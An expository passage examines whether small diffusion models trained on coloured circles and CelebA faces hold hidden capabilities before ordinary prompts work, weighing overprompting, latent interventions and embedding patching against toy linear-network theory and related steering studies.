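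This could also explain why ordinary prompting never succeeds in some runs. The loss never directly corrects what the model does with the small-and-blue vector, so whether the second phase finishes could depend on chance.

The model's response to blue may instead grow gradually, with an exaggerated input compensating while the response is still weak. The sweep of strengths did not rule this out.

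### Transplanting the embedding module

If the U-Net already has the capability at the turn and only the embedding module is holding prompts back, a better embedding module should make ordinary prompts work immediately. Park and colleagues test this with their third method, patching, which puts the embedding module from a run's last checkpoint into earlier checkpoints of the same run. With this change, the ordinary conditioning vector began to work at about the same step as the interventions in some of the five runs, but not in others.

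The main text and the appendix describe this result differently. According to the main text, patching works when the final checkpoint itself responds correctly to ordinary prompts, which suggests that the second phase "primarily involves aligning the input space to intermediate representations". The appendix reports only that patching works for some seeds, and concludes that the embedding module and the U-Net "*might*" take on separate roles in some runs (italics in the original). The appendix's wording better suits a mixed result from five runs.

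The main text's condition is reasonable, though. If the final model fails under ordinary prompts, its embedding module doesn't work even in its own network, so we can infer little about the earlier U-Net from a failed transplant.

In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues reported that patching worked well in runs whose accuracy reached about 100% and stayed there, while the accuracy of some other runs oscillated. The final version leaves this out. The oscillation matters because accuracy could be high or low when the last checkpoint was saved. Taking embedding modules from several late checkpoints would have shown whether the failures were partly due to the chance timing of the last one.

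A successful transplant has more than one possible explanation. The final embedding module may turn ordinary blue into much the same signal as the early module does, only stronger. The transplant would then have the same effect as overprompting, and we should expect both to start working at about the same time. Comparing the direction and length of the early and late embeddings would help test this explanation.

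Park and colleagues report transplanting the embedding module only from the last checkpoint into earlier ones. The opposite transplant would also help test whether this module is what holds ordinary prompts back. If it is, putting the module from step 6,000 into the finished U-Net should make those prompts fail again.

A failed transplant is also ambiguous, because the embedding module and the U-Net train together and the form of the signal between them can change during training. If it does, an early U-Net may be unable to use a late embedding even though it could draw small blue circles from a suitable one.

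It is also unclear which part of the model is meant to separate the concepts. According to the main text, the model has already disentangled them at the turn. The appendix suggests that the embedding module does this, and that it takes many more steps under ordinary prompting. Both could be true if the first claim is about the U-Net and the second about the embedding module, but then the model as a whole has only partly disentangled the concepts at the turn.

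Measuring the embeddings directly would help here. In the abstract of the workshop version, Park and colleagues suggest "embedding disentanglement" as another measure of capability, but they don't define it there. One simple way to measure it would be to change the colour value and the size value separately, then compare how the embedding changes. If the two changes point in nearly the same direction, the module hasn't separated the concepts. If the two-phase account is right, this overlap should keep falling after the turn in the runs where ordinary prompts eventually succeed.

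### An equation with the turn built in

Park and colleagues also wrote an equation for the model's path through concept space. Let $z_1$ be colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and $z_2$ size, from 0 for large to 1 for small. They describe the path as downhill motion on an energy function. When size has the stronger signal, this comes to

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{a}\big(d(t) - z_1\big), \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = a\,(1 - z_2)$$

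Each coordinate moves towards a target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The number $a$ depends on the difference between the two concept signals, and a value above 1 makes size change faster than colour. The size target is 1 throughout, but the colour target moves:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - \hat t)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 until shortly before $\hat t$ and then rises to nearly 1. Park and colleagues define $\hat t$ as the time when the model learns the concept.

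The two cases in the published equation seem to be swapped. With the paper's starting targets, neither target would ever move, so the version above follows the paper's description instead.

The simulated path heads for the small red corner and later turns towards small blue, much like the measured paths. It turns because the researchers chose to make the target move. The equation contains no network weights, training pictures or embedding module, so it can't explain why the model learns colour late or why ordinary prompts lag behind the interventions.

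Park and colleagues call the equation a phenomenological model, which is fair. But they also present the division of learning into two stages as an important conclusion from these results, even though the equation assumes those stages.

A bend doesn't even require a moving target. Suppose that the colour target is 1 from the start, that $a = 3$, and that the path begins at the large red corner. Then

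$$z_1 = 1 - e^{-t/3}, \qquad z_2 = 1 - e^{-3t}$$

When size has covered 90% of its distance, colour has covered only 23%. The path follows the red side of the square up to the corner and then turns towards blue, even though the colour has been improving throughout.

The moving target allows a model whose circles are between red and blue to make them redder before making them bluer. With fixed targets, the distance to the small blue corner can only shrink, but Yang and colleagues found that the error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again.

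### A weak response that grows

Yang and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a much simpler problem, which they call structured identity mapping. The network must return the vector of concept values it receives. The training vectors form clusters, one on each concept axis. Cluster $k$ has spread $\sigma_k$, and its centre is at distance $\mu_k$ from the origin. This distance represents the concept signal. The test vector is the sum of the cluster centres. If large red is the origin, the two clusters correspond to large blue and small red, and the test vector to small blue.

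The simplest network for this is a single matrix of weights. If those weights start out small, the output for concept $k$ is approximately

$$\text{output}_k = \big(1 - e^{-a_k t}\big)\,x_k, \qquad a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

where $x_k$ is the input value, $t$ the training time and $s$ the number of concepts. The weight from input $k$ to output $k$ grows in proportion to how far it still is from 1, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The exact solution has a second term that comes from the initial weights, but it starts small and fades.

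In one of their experiments, the two signals were 1 and 2, with a spread of 0.05. The corresponding rates are about 0.5 and 2, so the concept with twice the signal is learned four times as fast. This agrees with the circle study's finding that a stronger concept signal speeds up learning, and the faster learning involves no sudden event.

The formula also makes it easy to work out what an exaggerated input would do. The following is an illustrative calculation that neither team published. Suppose that a concept counts as present once the output reaches half its target. An input multiplied by $g$ gives an output multiplied by $g$, so it passes when $1 - e^{-a_k t} = 1/(2g)$:

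| Input | Time at which the concept counts as present |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.693/a_k$ |
| Doubled | $0.288/a_k$ |
| Quadrupled | $0.134/a_k$ |

Doubling the input lets the model succeed in less than half the training time, and quadrupling it in less than a fifth. Overprompting therefore works early even though the model's response grows smoothly, and the point in training at which the ability seems to appear depends on how much the tester amplifies the input.

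But this version exaggerates the gap. The origin here is red, and the strongest colour vector in the circle study is 2.75 times as far from red as ordinary blue is. The 4.5 in the earlier table was the distance from grey. If ordinary prompts pass at 8,000 steps, then by the formula this vector should pass at about 2,300. The interventions start to work at about 6,000, so something must hold the colour response back early in training.

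A second layer can do that. Yang and colleagues also analysed a network that multiplies the input by $UU^\top$, where $U$ is a matrix of weights and $U^\top$ its transpose. If we ignore the links between different concepts, the overall weight $w$ from a concept's input to its own output follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2a\,w(1 - w)$$

The weight grows slowly while it is tiny, fastest at one half, and slowly again near 1. An input multiplied by $g$ now passes $\ln(2g - 1)/(2a)$ before the ordinary one. If we choose $a$ so that the strongest vector leads by 2,000 steps, the five vectors in the circle study should start to work as follows:

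| Colour vector | Multiple of ordinary blue, measured from red | Calculated start (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 8,000 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.65) | 1.25 | 7,460 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) | 1.75 | 6,780 |
| (0.15, 0.15, 0.85) | 2.25 | 6,330 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | 2.75 | 6,000 |

The weight takes about 5,800 steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.9, more than a quarter of the training run. At step 3,000 it is about 0.02, so even the strongest vector gets just 6% of the way from red to blue. A gradual response can therefore reproduce both the failure of the interventions early in training and their success later.

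The calculation used the two starting times of 8,000 and 6,000 as inputs, so only the three values in between are predictions that can test the curve. The rates won't transfer from one problem to the other because the theory is for plain gradient descent, while the diffusion models use AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight.

The runs that keep failing are harder to explain this way. In the linear models, one weight handles colour for every input, so learning from large blue circles eventually fixes small ones too. A diffusion model can respond to the colour value differently depending on the size. If its response for small circles stalled at 0.3, say, the strongest overprompt would reach 0.83 and count as blue, while the ordinary vector would keep producing circles that count as red. A response close to 0.5 might also explain the oscillating runs, because small changes in the weights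 would push the result back and forth between red and blue. Neither of the linear models includes such an effect, so this explanation is a guess for now.

Yang and colleagues describe runs that never learn a concept, but these don't match the circle runs well. In their example with three concepts, the weight for one falls to zero before it can grow, and the network learns only the other two. Exaggerating the input would not help there, because any multiple of zero is still zero, whereas overprompting worked in all five circle runs.

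### What accuracy at each strength would show

Separate accuracies for the five overprompts would help distinguish the two accounts, but testing a stronger input would be better. On the S-shaped curve above, an input twice as strong as the strongest overprompt would start to work at about 4,900 steps. If the ability instead appears suddenly at 6,000 steps, that input should not help any earlier. Only a latent intervention can produce an input that strong, and the edit must be small enough not to ruin the picture.

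The milder overprompts would be less decisive. They could also lag under the two-phase account, since the model would still be learning to connect its input to the right signals. But if their starting times were spaced like those in the table, a separate second phase would be hard to reconcile with that spacing.

Another test is to vary the colour contrast. In the two-layer calculation, a weaker concept signal slows everything down in proportion. If overprompting starts to work in three quarters of the time that ordinary prompts need at one contrast, that ratio should hold at other contrasts, as long as the overprompts scale with the contrast and the initial weights are the same. Park and colleagues think that ordinary prompting can lag by an arbitrarily long time, depending on factors such as the concept signal, so they have no reason to expect a constant ratio.

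### A path that turns back

The two-layer network also explains how a model can seem to make progress on an unseen combination and then lose it. So far the calculation has left out the cross-links, the weights that connect the size input to the colour output and the other way round. With small initial weights, these grow early in training as well. Some invented numbers show the effect when the input is "small and blue", with a target of 1 for both concepts:

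| Stage | Colour weight | Cross-link | Size weight | Colour output | Size output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Later | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the early stage, two thirds of the blue in the output comes from the size input, even though the output seems to be moving toward small and blue. An input of "small and red" would give a colour output of 0.20, so the network is making everything small a little blue.

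Training then removes the mistake. Yang and colleagues' equation implies that, with signals of 1 and 2 and a colour weight still close to zero, the cross-link starts to shrink once the size weight passes about 0.77. As it shrinks, the output drifts back towards small red. The colour weight grows only later, and this brings the output to the correct corner.

Yang and colleagues call the early progress an "illusion of generalizing". This progress depends on the starting weights, because a cross-link that starts negative pushes the output away from blue instead. With more concepts, the output can turn back several times. They found examples in which the test error fell in three or four separate stretches, but they had to tune the random seeds to get them.

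This mechanism predicted that the error would fall, rise and fall again, and experiments on diffusion models then showed that pattern. The match is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve, and the experiments didn't identify cross-links inside the models.

Movement towards the small blue corner therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can use the colour value for small circles. An easy check would be to plot the path for small red circles as well. If both paths drift towards blue together, the colour value isn't responsible. In the two-layer theory, however, the later move away from small red reflects real learning. A similar check would be most useful for the three-concept runs, where no interventions back up the turns in the paths.

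### Is the change a phase transition?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that concept learning is "a well-controlled phase transition in model capability". Their reasons are that no protocol produced the right pictures before the change, and that the different protocols then began to work at about the same time, largely regardless of the seed.

The agreement across seeds is probably the better argument. A gradual account can explain it only if the response grows at nearly the same rate in every run up to about 6,000 steps and the runs diverge afterwards. That is possible, but Park and colleagues' account explains the agreement more directly.

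The sharpness of the change is weaker evidence, because accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose the response follows the S-shaped curve and individual pictures vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture counts as blue once it is more than halfway from red to blue. With the strongest overprompt, accuracy would then climb from 10% to 90% in about 850 steps, which looks like a jump on a graph of 20,000 steps. The underlying weight takes about 5,800 steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.9.

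Park and colleagues mark the stretch from 25% to 75% for several colour contrasts, as well as the 50% points, so they don't treat the change as instantaneous. But they show that stretch as a distance in concept space, not in training steps.

In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system gets larger. The researchers saw no qualitative change in wider networks, but that doesn't settle whether the rise became steeper. Until someone measures the steepness, "phase transition" is best read as a hypothesis about the shape of the curve.

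The delay resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and does well on test data only much later. Park and colleagues distinguish the two partly by their test data. Researchers usually study grokking on problems such as modular arithmetic, where test and training examples come from the same distribution, whereas small blue circles lie outside the diffusion model's training distribution.

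Park and colleagues' second distinction concerns what happens inside the network. Research on grokking has used hidden progress measures, quantities that can rise steadily while test performance shows no improvement. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), one of the works they cite, studies networks learning parity, which is whether the number of ones in a selected set of input bits is odd or even. Such measures suggest that a network builds its solution gradually. Park and colleagues argue that their models differ because the ability emerges suddenly "even at the level of latent representations".

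Their evidence doesn't quite reach that level. The latent intervention changes an internal signal, but the researchers still judge the result by whether the finished picture counts as small and blue. A performance test with a threshold like this can miss gradual change, which is why hidden progress measures are useful.

A progress measure for the circle models would be fairly easy to build. One could take a noisy picture of a small circle, change the colour value from red to blue, and record how far the predicted noise moves in the direction that would make the circle blue. This needs no finished pictures or classifier. If the shift grew steadily through the first 6,000 steps, the gradual account would be much more plausible. If it stayed near zero and then rose within a few hundred steps, Park and colleagues would have good evidence for a sudden transition.

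## Do the interventions reveal an ability or supply it?

The claim that a model has a hidden capability at 6,000 steps is an inference from what an altered model draws to what the unaltered model could already do:

1. With an altered colour value or embedded signal, the checkpoint draws small blue circles.
2. The alteration did not supply the ability to draw them.
3. So the unaltered checkpoint already had that ability.

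The images establish the first premise, apart from possible classifier mistakes. The premise about the alteration is much harder to establish. A program that pasted a blue disc into the finished image would also produce small blue circles with any checkpoint, even an untrained one, but this wouldn't show that the model could generate them.

The interventions may partly reveal the ability and partly supply it. If the gradual account is right, the model at 6,000 steps has a weak but real response to colour, which the tester strengthens.

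### What each protocol brings in

| Protocol | What it brings in | Where that comes from | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprompting | one exaggerated colour setting | the tester | 5 |
| Linear latent intervention | two directions and two strengths | directions apparently from the checkpoint itself, strengths from the tester | 16 |
| Embedding patching | a trained network for every residual block | the last checkpoint of the same run | 1 |

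Overprompting adds the least information from outside the checkpoint. The checkpoint's own embedding module encodes the vivid blue, and its own U-Net draws the circle. Choosing the best of five settings adds at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, far too few to describe an image.

However, the missing ability is also small. The model already draws small circles and lacks only the correct choice between two colours, which a single bit could specify. A better defence of overprompting is that the ordinary vector already specifies blue, so the tester exaggerates the request without adding anything to it.

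The linear intervention adds somewhat more outside information. Choosing one of sixteen settings supplies up to 4 bits, and the tester also chooses "large" as the concept to remove. The edited signal may be one that no conditioning vector could produce. But if the directions come from the same checkpoint, the intervention adds nothing from later training.

That last point matters because researchers sometimes take the direction from another model. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took the difference in activations between a basic and a further-trained version of one language model, and mapped this direction into a larger model that lacked the further training. In one test, the larger model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. They argue that the direction amplifies abilities the larger model already had. That may well be true, but the direction is also a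 product of another model's training, so the claim that the abilities were already present needs more support than it does in the circle study.

Embedding patching is the weakest evidence about the earlier model, because it replaces that model's embedding module with one trained for up to 14,000 more steps. If a patched checkpoint from step 6,000 draws small blue circles, its U-Net can draw them when given a suitable signal. But the unpatched model has to get that signal from its own embedding module. If that module couldn't yet produce it from any input, the model as a whole couldn't draw the circles, and the patch supplied the missing part.

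The embedding module could also do some of the combining. It receives size and colour together and has a nonlinear step, so it could learn to treat "small and blue" in a way that can't be predicted from how it treats each value alone. In patching's favour, it leaves the conditioning vector unchanged, and the later module never trained on small blue circles either. But that module can still carry over 14,000 steps of learning about the other three classes.

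### How much can tuning add?

The most serious objection to the inference is that tuning with enough freedom can make a network do things it never learned. Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested an extreme case of this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, using the kind of network behind most language models. They gave small transformers random weights and froze the intermediate layers, which do most of the computing. They then trained only the embeddings, which turn each input symbol into a vector, and the final layer, which turns the result into a prediction.

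They tried four tasks: adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The accuracies are medians over ten random starts:

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
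| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Training only the input side gave perfect accuracy on every task except addition with remainder, where the network reached 68.3% on its training examples but only 1.2% on new ones. The circle interventions also act on the input side, so the objection that they supply the ability is plausible.

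Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network "can already perform the target task" and only needs a suitable encoding. One could equally say that training the encoding supplied the ability. Their explanation is that a wide random network contains many simple computations, each confined to a few dimensions of its activity, and that training the embeddings steers the input into one that happens to perform the task.

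The same experiments show limits to what random networks can do. When the task was to memorize random associations, a network with random layers learned 4.5% of them, against 80.5% for a fully trained one. Random networks could imitate another small network only when that network's hidden layers were very narrow, and the error rose sharply as their width went from 12 to 16 to 32. But changing the colour of one circle is probably a simple, low-dimensional computation too, so these limits do little to rule out that the interventions supply the ability.

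The studies differ more in how much they tuned. In the random-network experiments, the parentheses task had the smallest vocabulary, with four symbols. With up to 60 positions and a width of 1,024, that comes to roughly 70,000 trained numbers. Addition with remainder had over 400,000. Gradient descent adjusted all of them on examples of the task the network was meant to perform. Park and colleagues chose from five colours or sixteen pairs of strengths, and ran no gradient descent on small blue circles. The random-network result is therefore weak evidence against overprompting, though it does give reason for caution about patching.

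Prompts can also supply an ability rather than reveal one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt can reconstruct a kernel estimator in a transformer whose weights are all random. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on the closer ones. Random weights contain no information about those examples, so the prompt has to supply it. How much information a tester puts in therefore matters more than whether it enters as a prompt or as an edit to the activations.

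### When a direction works for the wrong reason

An intervention can be misleading even without thousands of tuned numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how intervening along one direction can change a network's output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. It copies its input to units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. With an input of 1, the units are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. The obvious way to make the network behave as if its input were 3 is to set unit 3 to 3.

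Another edit that works is to copy the activation along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 from a run with input 3. This adds $(1, 1, 0)$, so the units become $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The output is correct even though unit 3, which normally carries the signal, still contains 1. The edit uses the difference in unit 1 between the two runs, which has no effect on the output, to activate unit 2, which can affect the output but normally never varies.

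Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete a sentence that names two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and leaves the model to predict who receives it. They trained a direction to transfer information about which person the sentence named first, and copied the activation along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

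| What they copied in one internal layer | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% (the preference grew) |
| One trained direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |

They then searched for a direction in a version of the layer with random weights, adding the direction's effect to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect. Success therefore depended more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer had learned.

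In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that other researchers dispute this interpretation, but find a related problem in how researchers choose directions. A trained direction often changes the output more than copying the whole internal state that contains it, which happens when the rest of the state offsets part of the direction's effect. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, one direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the full input change, with no reward for exceeding it, brought the two effects close together at the last state before the output.

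For the circle study, the useful comparison is between the linear intervention and a replacement of the whole embedded signal, which requires no tuning of a direction. Overprompting already comes close to such a replacement. The conditioning vector reaches the U-Net only through the embedding module, so overprompting with a vivid small blue circle replaces the whole embedded signal with the module's own embedding of that circle. The linear intervention and overprompting both start to work at about 6,000 steps, which is reassuring. If the linear intervention had worked thousands of steps before any overprompt, we should suspect that it had found a route the model doesn't use.

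Nobody trained the blue and large directions to produce small blue circles, which is another reason to think the interventions reveal an ability rather than supply it. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at bottlenecks, places through which all the relevant information has to pass. At a bottleneck in GPT-2, they found a direction that kept most of its effect when they removed the part least connected to the output. The embedded signal is a bottleneck for the request, though the U-Net also gets information from the noisy picture. An edit with a large $\alpha$ could still push the signal well outside its normal range and activate something the model never uses, so this evidence reduces the suspicion that the edit supplies the ability but doesn't remove it.

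### What failure before the turn can and cannot answer

The same interventions fail before the turn, which answers the crudest version of the objection, but only for the interventions that Park and colleagues tried. Three protocols can't support their claim that before the turn the model can't produce the right pictures "regardless of the protocol". Suppose someone let gradient descent adjust the embedded signal freely, block by block, until a checkpoint from step 3,000 drew small blue circles. Given the results with random transformers, it wouldn't be very surprising if this worked, especially once the model could draw small red and large blue circles. If it did, the turn would be the point where the ability becomes easy to reach, and some form of it would exist earlier.

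Park and colleagues don't report several controls that would make the premise about the alteration much easier to defend:

- **Random directions.** Replace the blue direction with random ones of the same length and run the same sixteen settings. If small circles also turn blue, there is nothing special about the blue direction.
- **A red request.** Apply the same edits to the embedding of "small and red". If the circles turn blue just as readily, the edit is choosing the colour and the request hardly matters.
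- **A model that has never seen blue.** Train on large and small red circles only, then overprompt with blue. The reds vary slightly in their blue component, so a model might extrapolate from those shades. If it did, success in the main experiment would not require the model to transfer blue from large circles to small ones.
- **Free tuning at early checkpoints.** Optimize the embedded signal before the turn and record how large an edit it takes to succeed.

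Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly language models' outputs respond to different directions of equal length. Directions computed from the average difference between texts with and without a concept had 90% more effect than random ones. If the same holds for the circle models, a random direction might fail simply because it hardly changes the picture. A better control would include some random edits that match the blue edit in the size of their effect as well as in length.

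### Does steering only raise outputs that were already likely?

Shafran and Geva also tested whether steering introduces new outputs or favours ones that a language model was already likely to produce. They used 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added directions to the models' activations at increasing strengths and recorded which tokens (words or pieces of words) became more probable. A separate language model judged whether the text was still fluent.

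While fluency stayed at or above 80% of its maximum, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had been in the most likely 2.5% before the intervention. Other tokens gained substantial probability only under stronger interventions, when the text was breaking down, and two of the models mostly kept to their likely tokens even then. Random directions gave the same pattern, so it seems to come mainly from the context rather than the chosen direction.

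This supports the view that interventions reveal abilities, but less strongly than it first seems to. Llama 3.1, one of the four models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% contains around 3,200 tokens and can include many unlikely continuations.

Part of the result also follows from how language models calculate probabilities. Raising a token's score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. To reach a probability of 10%, a token at 1% needs its odds multiplied by 11, while a token at one in a million needs them multiplied by about 110,000. Any moderate edit will therefore favour tokens that already have a reasonable chance.

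Small changes can also add up over a text. If an intervention makes a model choose twenty tokens in a row that each had a 1% chance, every token may have been among the likely ones, but the original chance of that sequence was $10^{-40}$. The experiment shows that steering mostly selects next words that were already among the likely ones, but it doesn't show that the model would ever have written the resulting passage without steering.

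The finding carries over to images only loosely. A diffusion model predicts noise as continuous numbers rather than assigning a probability to each candidate picture. An intervention can therefore shift a circle's color gradually through purple, whereas there is nothing halfway between two tokens. In the circle study, the model also makes a hundred predictions for each picture, so small changes can accumulate.

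One could answer the same question about the circles fairly directly by generating several thousand pictures from a checkpoint at 6,000 steps with the ordinary vector and counting the small blue ones. If they made up 1% of the pictures, the interventions would be making an existing output more common, which is the clearest kind of revealing. A sample of 32 pictures is too small, because even if none showed a small blue circle, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. If none of 3,000 pictures did, the limit would be about 0.1%.

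Finding none would not prove that the intervention supplied the ability, because the model's response to the ordinary colour value might be too weak.

### Four definitions, one checkpoint

Whether the model "has" the capability at 6,000 steps also depends on what the word means. The following verdicts assume that the interventions have just started to work and that ordinary prompts still mostly fail:

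| Definition of a capability | Does the checkpoint have it? |
|---|---|
| Success under any protocol | Yes |
| Consistent success across ordinary variations of the prompt | No, but it is latent |
| Reliable success if the model "tried" | Depends on what counts as trying |
| Success within a limited budget of intervention | Yes with five colour settings, no with only the ordinary vector |

Park and colleagues' definition is closest to the first. It is so broad that an untrained network can meet it, which makes it of little use for finding out when training produced an ability. If any protocol counts, a wide random transformer can already add ten-digit numbers, and the circle model may well have been able to draw small blue circles before the turn.

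Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as behaviour that appears consistently across a range of questions and prompts, even when these change slightly. They call a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. The circle checkpoint fits the definition of latent quite well. Patching is harder to place, because it doesn't train the patched model further but does bring in the results of training done elsewhere.

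In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On the simplest reading, a circle model tries to draw a small blue circle whenever it receives the ordinary vector for one. At 6,000 steps it mostly fails when it tries, so on this reading it lacks the capability.

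We could also count the model as trying only when the U-Net receives an internal signal for "small and blue". If Park and colleagues' two-phase account is right, the ordinary vector doesn't yet produce that signal, so the model isn't trying, and the interventions show that it succeeds when it tries. If the response to colour is instead just weak, the model is trying but doing poorly. The conditional account therefore can't settle the question until we know why ordinary prompts fail. We would also have to check that making the model try doesn't give it the ability, which was the original difficulty.

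Limiting how much intervention is allowed seems the most useful standard for the circle experiment, because it makes the claim specific enough to test. One of five colour settings works at 6,000 steps, but at 3,000 steps none of them works, and neither do any of the sixteen latent edits. The choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary, and there is no obvious common scale for a brighter colour, a longer direction and a transplanted network. Researchers could avoid choosing a single limit by reporting the smallest intervention that works at each checkpoint, separately for each protocol. This would also help show whether the change at about 6,000 steps was sudden.

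## Does the gap appear with photographs and in large text-to-image models?

The gap appears in one experiment with photographs of faces, where ordinary prompting never caught up with the latent interventions. Several teams have also got better pictures from large text-to-image models by changing the text embeddings without changing the image network. These results resemble those of the circle study, but the teams worked with finished models whose training data they hadn't chosen.

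### Women in hats and smiling women

Park and colleagues used CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits labelled for attributes such as gender, smiling and wearing a hat. They shrank the portraits to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a model on them with the same architecture and optimizer as the circle model. Each experiment used two attributes and left one of their four combinations out of the training set. The conditioning vector contained four values, each zero or one, instead of the colour and size values. They trained the model for 2 million steps, 100 times as many as for the circles.

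When the held-out combination was women with hats, ordinary prompting never worked, and the model's path ended close to women without hats. Latent interventions did produce women with hats, and the accuracy of these interventions rose at around 500,000 steps. If the model acquired the capability then, it stayed hidden for the remaining 1.5 million steps. Park and colleagues plot this accuracy but discuss only when it rises, not how high.

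The other experiment held out smiling women. The path first headed for women who weren't smiling and then turned, much as in the circle runs, but it never reached the corner for smiling women. After the turn, the model got worse on one attribute as it improved on the other. The main text says that this model learned to generalize, while the appendix says that it had not fully generalized after 2 million steps. The appendix describes the result in more detail, so it is probably more reliable. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because there were 30,000 pictures per combination and the model saw each picture about 1,400 times.

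Neither experiment reproduces the whole circle result. Park and colleagues describe a turn for smiling women and successful interventions for women with hats, but they don't show interventions starting to work at a turn in either case. There were also at most about four face runs, because each takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor and they estimate that all the experiments in the paper need roughly 100 hours.

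The face experiments can't test the claim about concept signal either, because nobody can calculate that signal for photographs. Park and colleagues expected gender to have a stronger signal than smiling, and the model did learn gender first, but they couldn't vary the signal to see whether the order changed.

Photographs also make it harder to be sure that the model was never trained on the held-out combination. If CelebA's labellers missed some women's hats, the training set included women in hats labelled as women without hats. An intervention might then make the model generate a combination it had already learned from those photographs.

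### Steering with pictures of the target

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) later trained small text-to-image models on CelebA portraits with captions such as "a man wearing a hat". At first every man in the training set wore a hat and no woman did. They then added men without hats, so the set contained the same three combinations as in Park and colleagues' experiment and lacked only women with hats.

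To steer a trained model, the researchers froze its weights and used gradient descent to find a vector that helped it remove noise from 100 pictures of the target. They added this vector to either the text embedding or the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer. On average over four models, steering consistently produced women with hats more often than prompting did.

A separate team found the same gap, which is encouraging. But the vector for the narrowest layer contains 8,192 adjustable numbers, whose values were determined by 100 photographs of women in hats. This adds much more outside information than choosing a few strengths for an existing direction, so the result is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. The researchers also plotted the better of the two steering methods against a single prompt.

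The missing pictures may not explain all of the trouble in Park and colleagues' experiment. Women with hats still had the lowest accuracy when the training set contained all four combinations in equal numbers, so the combination may be difficult in itself.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could control the training data more closely with drawings of two overlapping shapes, where the colours and shapes gave 54 combinations. The gap depended heavily on what they left out:

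| Missing from the training set | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One combination out of 54 | high accuracy, the best of the methods | similar when applied to the text embedding |
| Every picture with a square in front | fails | above 50% when applied to the text embedding |
| Blue without a circle, and a circle without blue, in the back position | fails | moderately high accuracy |

The first row shows that an unseen combination doesn't always produce a gap. Ordinary prompts were enough for a model that had seen each colour and shape in many other combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, with the number of images fixed, models trained on a wider variety of combinations did better on unseen ones. In the circle and face experiments, the model saw only one kind of blue circle and one kind of person in a hat, which is close to the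 least favourable case. A large model trained on web images has seen hats on many kinds of people, so any gap for ordinary combinations like these is probably smaller.

Steering also had limits. When the captions never mentioned one of the two face attributes, accuracy was about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they mentioned neither, it was about 25%. The steering vectors in these tests also came from pictures of the target, so such pictures are evidently not enough to make steering work. How the model has learned the concept also matters, which makes the successes somewhat better evidence of an existing ability.

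### Better text embeddings for Stable Diffusion

Park and colleagues also tried overprompting on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model from 2022. It improves combinations of concepts in their example pictures, and they conclude that the method works "at least to some extent" in such models. They give no scores or success rates, so it is unclear how often overprompting helps, or whether another random seed would have helped just as much.

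Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*. Stable Diffusion v1.4 gets its text embeddings from CLIP, a separately trained network that roughly corresponds to the embedding module in the circle model. Given a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow vase", Stable Diffusion may leave out an object or give it the wrong colour. Zarei and colleagues asked whether the image network could do better with a different embedding.

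They froze the U-Net and started from CLIP's embedding of a prompt. Gradient descent then adjusted this embedding so that the U-Net became better at removing noise from good pictures of the same scene. They repeated this for the colour, texture and shape prompts in T2I-CompBench, a collection of test prompts that combine objects and attributes. A vision-language model scored the results by answering questions about whether each object had the right attribute, with 1 as the highest score:

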